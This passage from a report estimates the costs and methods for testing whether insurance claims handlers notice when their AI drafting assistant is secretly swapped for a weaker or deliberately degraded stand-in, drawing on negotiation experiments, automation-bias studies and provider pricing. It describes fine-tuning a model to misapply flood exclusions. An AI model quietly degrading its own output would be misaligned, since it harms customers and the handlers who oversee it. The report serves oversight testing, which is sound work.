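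Haiku, the weaker model, got worse deals than Opus. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models' deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and they ranked the results without knowing which model was which. Seventeen preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

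A sample of 28 people is too small to prove that employees couldn't tell the difference. The true share who would prefer the Opus results could be anywhere from about 43% to 79%. Anthropic also asked employees about the deals rather than the model. A person may see that a bike sold for $38 without knowing that a better negotiator would have got $65. The models completed every deal without consulting the employees they represented.

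A claims handler can check the draft against the policy and the customer's letter, which is an advantage over the employees. But unlike the employees, who saw the results of all four markets, the handler never sees the letter the reference model would have written. If the stand-in writes an acceptable letter that leaves out a useful explanation, the handler may send it without noticing the omission.

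The project also shows how a company can test a weaker model on people without harming them much. Employees carried out only the deals from one of the markets where everybody had Opus, so nobody lost money because of Haiku. Similarly, the insurer could have the stand-in draft replies to past claims. Handlers would review these drafts as usual, while the real letters went out separately. The handlers would have to believe the claims were live, which is hard to ensure if they can look up the customer.

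### Style and other cues

People may judge an answer by cues that have little to do with whether it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model contradicted a physician's correct answer, the physician kept that answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also raised physicians' acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%.

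The study compared cases with and without citations, so the cases may have differed in other ways, and physicians were rarely right when the model was wrong. Still, the gap is very large. Handlers could miss many more of a stand-in's mistakes if it quotes policy clauses beside them than if it gives only an amount.

Explanations can have a similar effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. It is less clear whether fluent writing alone has this effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* says that fluency makes advice more credible, while *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

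These cues could distort an exercise in either direction. A small model that writes clumsily may make handlers suspicious of drafts whose amounts are correct. They would seem to have noticed the decline, even though they would have missed a real regression that left the writing intact. If the stand-in writes as smoothly as the reference model, its style gives handlers no warning, and the exercise is a harder and fairer test of whether they notice errors.

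A swap in the middle of a conversation hides some of the change in style. Even when Tian trained the text classifier on such swaps, it identified Haiku only 62% of the time when Haiku took over from Sonnet. A handler partway through a claim may also miss the change, although people may react to cues that the classifier doesn't use. In Project Deal, the employees' instructions may have hidden differences in style. One employee asked for an agent that talked like a down-and-out cowboy, and either model would have been imitating that voice.

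The insurer could add a control group to find out what its handlers are reacting to. One group would use the stand-in, another the usual assistant, and a third the reference model with instructions to match the stand-in's length, layout and tone. If 30% of handlers using the stand-in reported a change, compared with 25% using the restyled model and 5% using the usual assistant, then most of those who noticed the stand-in would have noticed its style. The engineer should first test the restyled model on the reference set, because style instructions can reduce quality, as Anthropic's word limit did.

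Asking people afterwards is cheaper but less reliable, because many handlers will remember having had doubts once they hear about the swap. Before it reveals anything, the insurer should ask an open question, such as whether anything about the day's work was unusual, and have someone sort the replies by whether they mention wrong facts, style, speed or something else.

### Reporting a suspicion

A person who senses that something is wrong may blame themselves instead of the model. *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarizes research that includes the chess experiment, and reports that designers lost confidence in themselves when an AI's accuracy changed, whether it got better or worse. In the chess experiment, poor AI performance lowered people's self-confidence, which affected whether they accepted its suggestions. Self-confidence and confidence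 in the AI had opposite effects on that decision. A failing assistant might therefore make an unsure handler more willing to accept its drafts and less willing to call the service desk about them.

Handlers who check an answer with a colleague may still miss an error. Liu points out that a shared model can give the same misleading recommendation to many members of a team, and suggests that future tests measure whether escalation and human override still work when this happens. If every handler in an exercise has the stand-in, a colleague may get the same wrong amount and confirm it. If only a few handlers have it, their colleagues may be able to catch the error.

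## Estimates of what a stand-in costs to build and validate

No organization appears to have published a budget for an exercise with a stand-in. An insurer that wants one has to combine providers' public prices with guesses about how long each job takes. The guesses could be wrong by half in either direction, but if the insurer values an hour of an engineer's or claims expert's time at $100, labor costs so much more than computing that the main items would stay the same.

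### Redirecting requests to another hosted model

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50. In late September, OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna.

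If each of the insurer's 800 afternoon drafts takes 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the afternoon's drafts cost $14.40 with Opus 5.5 and $0.36 with Haiku 5.5. An older model can cost more than a newer one. Anthropic still lists Claude Sonnet 4 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $10 for Sonnet 5.5.

The insurer mostly pays for an engineer's time. The work might take 20 hours and cost $2,000: eight hours for a gateway rule with a tested way to reverse it, six for format checks and six for matching the usual speed. An insurer without a gateway might need another 80 hours to install one.

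Nguyen, in *Fault-injecting our LLM provider to trust Bifrost fallbacks*, shows why the gateway needs testing. Buildkite, a software company, uses a model to summarize failed builds. In a 45-minute exercise, Nguyen made the main provider's replies fail or arrive 30 seconds late to see whether the gateway would switch to another company's model. The gateway switched properly only after Nguyen limited retries and set a time limit for replies. One prompt also relied on formatting specific to OpenAI's models. The exercise covered outages and delays but not poorer summaries, and Nguyen does not say how long it took to prepare.

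The engineer can record the reference model's response times for a few days and have the gateway delay the stand-in's answers to match. If the assistant shows text while the model is still writing, the gateway also has to slow the text down. A stand-in that is too slow is harder to fix. Anthropic sells a faster mode for some models, but for the older Opus 5 it costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

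The engineer can no longer weaken a current Claude model by raising its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic removed the setting from the latest version of its interface in October 2026. Older versions reject any unusual temperature for recent models. The insurer also can't use B3IT on those models, because that test needs the lowest temperature.

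### When the older version disappears

Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, about 14 months after the date in its name, and will retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they sell, so a version may remain available there longer.

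OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, but it may withdraw a preview with two weeks' notice. That is a risk for an insurer that rehearses an update with a preview of the next version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, so customers can no longer use OpenAI's standard service to make the swap that Thread Transfer suggested.

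OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model. It also publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable format, so an engineer can write a short program to warn the insurer before its stand-in is shut down.

### Running a quantized open model

An insurer whose assistant already uses an open-weight model can quantize that model and run the copy itself. The main computing cost depends on memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and about 35 GB at 4 bits, plus working memory.

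Together AI, which hosts open models, charges $5.49 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia chip with 80 GB of memory. Runpod rents a version of the same chip for $4.39 an hour on its secure service, or from $2.69 on its community service. The 4-bit copy fits on one H100, while the original needs at least two.

With Together AI, a four-hour afternoon would cost about $22, and 20 hours of setup, trials and the exercise would cost $110. If somebody forgot to switch the machine off, the bill would reach about $3,950 after 30 days. The afternoon's drafts total 400,000 output tokens, an average of 28 per second. One H100 can probably manage that, but the engineer should test it at the insurer's busiest time.

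Choosing, quantizing and securing the model might take 30 hours on top of the 20 for the gateway, so the build would cost about $5,100. An insurer that rents a closed model would have to use a different company's open model as the stand-in, and its errors would differ from the rented model's at any numerical precision.

Some companies sell access to quantized models by the token. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed a 4-bit version of Inkling, the company's largest open model, at $1.00 and $4.05 per million tokens. At those prices, the 800 drafts would cost $3.22. But hosts retire these copies too. Doubleword's *Inkling* records that Doubleword shut down its own 4-bit version on October 30 and recommended a different model. An insurer that keeps the weights can run the same copy for as long as it has suitable hardware and software.

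### Training a model to fail on flood claims

An insurer starting a stand-in now would probably need an open model, because few businesses can still fine-tune OpenAI's. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will stop letting existing customers start new jobs on January 6, 2027. It also removes fine-tuned models when it retires their base models. Microsoft continued to offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o to customers who had signed up by March 31, 2026, but it will retire those deployments a year later.

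The price of a training job depends on the amount of text and the number of times the model goes through it:

cost = tokens in the examples × passes × price per token

Suppose the insurer prepares 1,000 flood claims with wrong answers, each 2,500 tokens long, and trains a model on them in three passes, for a total of 7.5 million tokens. At Thinking Machines' prices, training would cost $31 for Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, and from about $3 to $240 for other models on its price list. Together AI also charges by the total number of tokens, with a $4 minimum for most models. It refunds jobs that fail for technical reasons, but not jobs that run properly and produce a useless stand-in.

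Five attempts at different strengths would therefore cost about $154. Preparing the examples costs more. An engineer could use software to rewrite past letters so that they all misapply the exclusion in the same way, and an expert could check 200 of them in about 17 hours. The build would cost about $10,000, including 30 more hours of engineering than the quantized copy needs.

| Stand-in | Engineer's time | Expert's time | Computing | Approximate cost |
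|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or older hosted model | 20 hours | None | Under $20 | $2,000 |
| Quantized open model | 50 hours | None | $110 | $5,100 |
| Open model trained to fail | 80 hours | 17 hours | $260 | $10,000 |

### Validating the stand-in

Before any testing, the insurer should write down how much accuracy it wants the stand-in to lose. For example, if the reference model gets 95% of drafts right, the target for the stand-in might be about 90%, a slightly larger loss than those providers have published.

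The engineer then runs both models on a reference set of 700 past claims, using the full harness, and stores the answers. About 220 claims might be enough to detect a five-point loss, but a larger set shows more about which claims the stand-in gets wrong. A second run of the reference model shows its normal variation.

Next, experts mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose the stand-in gets 42 claims wrong that the reference model got right, and 7 right that the reference model got wrong. The net loss is 35 claims, or five percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. If the loss is instead 12 points, the insurer should choose a milder stand-in before spending more on validation.

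The experts also sort the errors by type of claim and type of mistake, such as a missed exclusion or wrong arithmetic. In this example, the reference model makes 35 errors and the stand-in makes 70. With 100 cases for each of seven types of claim, the stand-in would average ten errors per type, which could reflect a true error rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Anyone who trains a stand-in to fail on flood claims therefore needs extra flood claims in the reference set.

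If the insurer has drafts from a real incident, it should sort their errors the same way and compare them with the stand-in's. Most insurers probably have no such drafts yet, but storing them is cheap. Anthropic estimates that 2,500 tokens of web text take up about 10 kilobytes, so roughly a year's worth of claims and drafts (400,000) would take up about 4 GB. Protecting the customers' personal data will cost more than storing it.

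Experts who have not seen the drafts before can then test the resemblance. The insurer shows them 100 pairs of wrong drafts, each with one draft from the incident and one from the stand-in, and asks which came from the incident. Guessing would give about 50 right answers. The test has a good chance of detecting experts who can pick the incident draft 64% of the time, but it could easily miss a weaker ability.

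Without an archive, the insurer can only compare the stand-in with the healthy model. It should show the experts correct drafts from both, so that mistakes don't give the stand-in away. If the experts can still tell the two apart, the handlers may also notice the swap from the style or layout.

Finally, somebody has to check that the stand-in does nothing worse than intended, such as insulting a customer or revealing another person's details. If n test answers contain no serious failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3 / n. After 300 clean answers, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or eight serious failures in an afternoon of 800 drafts. The insurer would need 3,000 clean answers to show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. It may be cheaper to block the most dangerous letters automatically, such as those that state an amount above the policy limit.

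### The cost of 700 cases

The two models produce 1,400 answers between them. If both cost as much as Opus 5.5, the computing works out as follows:

input = 1,400 × 2,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $11.20

output = 1,400 × 500 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $14.00

The total is $25.20, or about $13 with Haiku 5.5 as the stand-in. Anthropic halves its prices for customers who submit requests in a batch and wait for the results. A model that reasons before answering writes more tokens, but even at 3,000 output tokens per answer the cost would be about $95.

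Grading is far more expensive. At five minutes per answer, experts need about 117 hours, which costs $11,700. Cutting the time to four minutes would save the insurer about $2,300, more than 90 times what it spent on tokens.

| Validation work | Assumption | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run both models | 700 cases each | $25 |
| Grade the answers | 1,400 at 5 minutes | $11,700 |
| Sort the errors | 105 at 5 minutes | $900 |
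| Compare drafts without labels | 100 pairs at 10 minutes | $1,700 |
| Check for serious failures | 300 answers at 2 minutes | $1,000 |
| **Total** | About 152 hours | **$15,300** |

These figures are for an insurer that already has 700 claims with known good answers. If an expert had to spend ten minutes establishing the right answer for each claim, the reference set would cost another $11,700, though the insurer could use it for years. A fine-tuned stand-in also needs a third set of answers, from the same open model before the bad training, and grading that set adds about $5,800.

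### Letting a model grade the answers

A model could mark all 1,400 answers for about $22, if each check took 3,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens at the Opus 5.5 price. But an imperfect grader also distorts the measured loss. If it is equally good at judging both models' answers, then:

measured loss = real loss × (share of wrong answers flagged − share of good answers flagged)

With the healthy grader's rates from the earlier example, 80% and 5%, a real loss of five points appears as 5 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 3.75 points. The engineer can correct for this if they know both rates.

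A bigger risk is that the grader is worse at judging the stand-in. If it flags only 60% of the stand-in's wrong answers, the measured loss falls to 1.75 points. The insurer might then reject a suitable stand-in as too mild, or use a much harsher one than it intended. A grader that runs on the reference model may also miss the same kinds of errors as that model.

Having experts mark only some of the answers would cut the total cost of validation to about $6,100. At the original rates, the grader flags about 149 of the 1,400 answers. Experts could mark all of those and a random 151 of the rest in 25 hours, for $2,500.

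The cheaper method leaves some doubt about how many errors the grader missed. The grader would pass about 21 wrong answers, but the experts' sample would contain only two or three of them. If the sample happened to contain none, the insurer might conclude that the grader misses nothing. For a first stand-in, it is probably worth having people mark every answer. The insurer can then use those marks to measure how well the grader works before relying on it for later checks.

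### Rechecking after an update

The insurer has validated its stand-in against one version of the reference model. If an update raises the reference model from 95% correct to 97% while the stand-in stays at 90%, the gap grows from five points to seven, and the updated model may also get different claims right.

If neither the stand-in nor the harness has changed, experts need to grade only the new reference model's answers. That takes 58 hours and costs about $5,800. Anthropic released five versions of Opus in 2026, from 4.6 to 5.5, so an insurer that adopted each one would have spent about $29,000 on rechecks. It could save money by staying on one version for longer, and Anthropic has promised to keep Opus 5.5 until at least September 22, 2027.

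A change to the harness can also make the stand-in outdated. Pan argues in *Fallback Path Atrophy* that backup systems often stop working because engineers change the main system. Tests that use recorded responses may keep passing because the recordings don't change. Pan recommends putting a backup model through the same quality tests as the main one. For the insurer, running the stand-in on all 700 claims every week would cost about 32 cents with Haiku 5.5. Software could check the format and the amounts, and people would need to look only if something had changed.

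### The cost of each exercise

Running the exercise may cost more than building the stand-in. Afterward, somebody has to review the 800 drafts to count the errors and correct any wrong letters that customers received. At five minutes each, this takes 67 hours and costs $6,700. The insurer must do most of this review even if it only wants to know whether anyone noticed the change, because real customers may have received wrong letters.

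If exercises ran quarterly, as AWS recommends, reviews would cost about $27,000 a year. An exercise that lasted for days, as the real losses did, would cost more. Five afternoons with a stand-in would produce 4,000 drafts, which would cost about $33,000 to review.

If the exercise used past claims instead of live ones, the insurer could review only a sample of the drafts, but it would pay 40 handlers for an afternoon in which they did no real work, which comes to $8,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. The insurer could also send only eight handlers' requests to the stand-in. Reviewing their 160 drafts would cost about $1,300 an afternoon, so reviewing a five-day exercise would cost about as much as reviewing one afternoon with all 40.

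### One stand-in for a whole sector

If 20 insurers each validated their own stand-in, they would spend about $306,000 in total. A coordinator could instead validate one stand-in for $15,300, and each insurer would then check it on 220 of its own claims in its own harness. Each check would produce 440 answers, which would cost about $3,700 to grade, bringing the total to about $89,000.

The saving is smaller if the insurers use different reference models, because the coordinator has to compare the stand-in with each of them. The estimate excludes the cost of legal agreements, coordination and a common reference set free of customers' personal data. If the coordinator misses a dangerous fault in the stand-in, that fault could affect every participant.

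### Cheaper ways to test people

If the insurer only wants to know how often handlers catch errors, it can plant wrong drafts. Forty, or one per handler, would double the afternoon's usual number of errors. If each takes 15 minutes to write and five to check, the set costs about $1,300. The insurer also needs software that stops a planted draft from reaching a customer, which might take 30 hours to build and cost $3,000.

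Nobody has to review the other drafts afterwards. Forty errors give a rough estimate of the team's catch rate, give or take about 12 percentage points if the rate is 80%. They are far too few to compare individual handlers, since the airport needed about 100 projected threats per person. Planted drafts do not depend on a model version, but someone must update them when the policies change.

Replaying wrong drafts from the archive is cheaper and uses real model errors. With a grader like the one above and a normal error rate of 5%, an expert would read about 88 flagged drafts to find 40 wrong ones, which would take seven hours and cost about $730. However, the set would contain only errors that the grader can detect, and those may also be easier for people to catch. Old drafts can also look out of place if the assistant's layout has changed.

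| Method | To set up | For each afternoon | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hosted model, fully validated | $17,300 | $6,700 | Catching and noticing |
| Planted wrong drafts | $3,000 | $1,300 | Catching |
| Replayed wrong drafts | $3,000 | $730 | Catching errors that a model really made |
| A handler told to report a problem | Almost nothing | $200 for an observer | Escalation |

An insurer with a small budget could start by planting faulty drafts and testing escalation, for about $4,500 in total. If handlers miss most of the planted errors, or their reports never reach the engineer who controls the gateway, the insurer already has something to fix. A stand-in becomes worth its higher price when both tests go well and the insurer still does not know whether anyone would notice that the model has changed.
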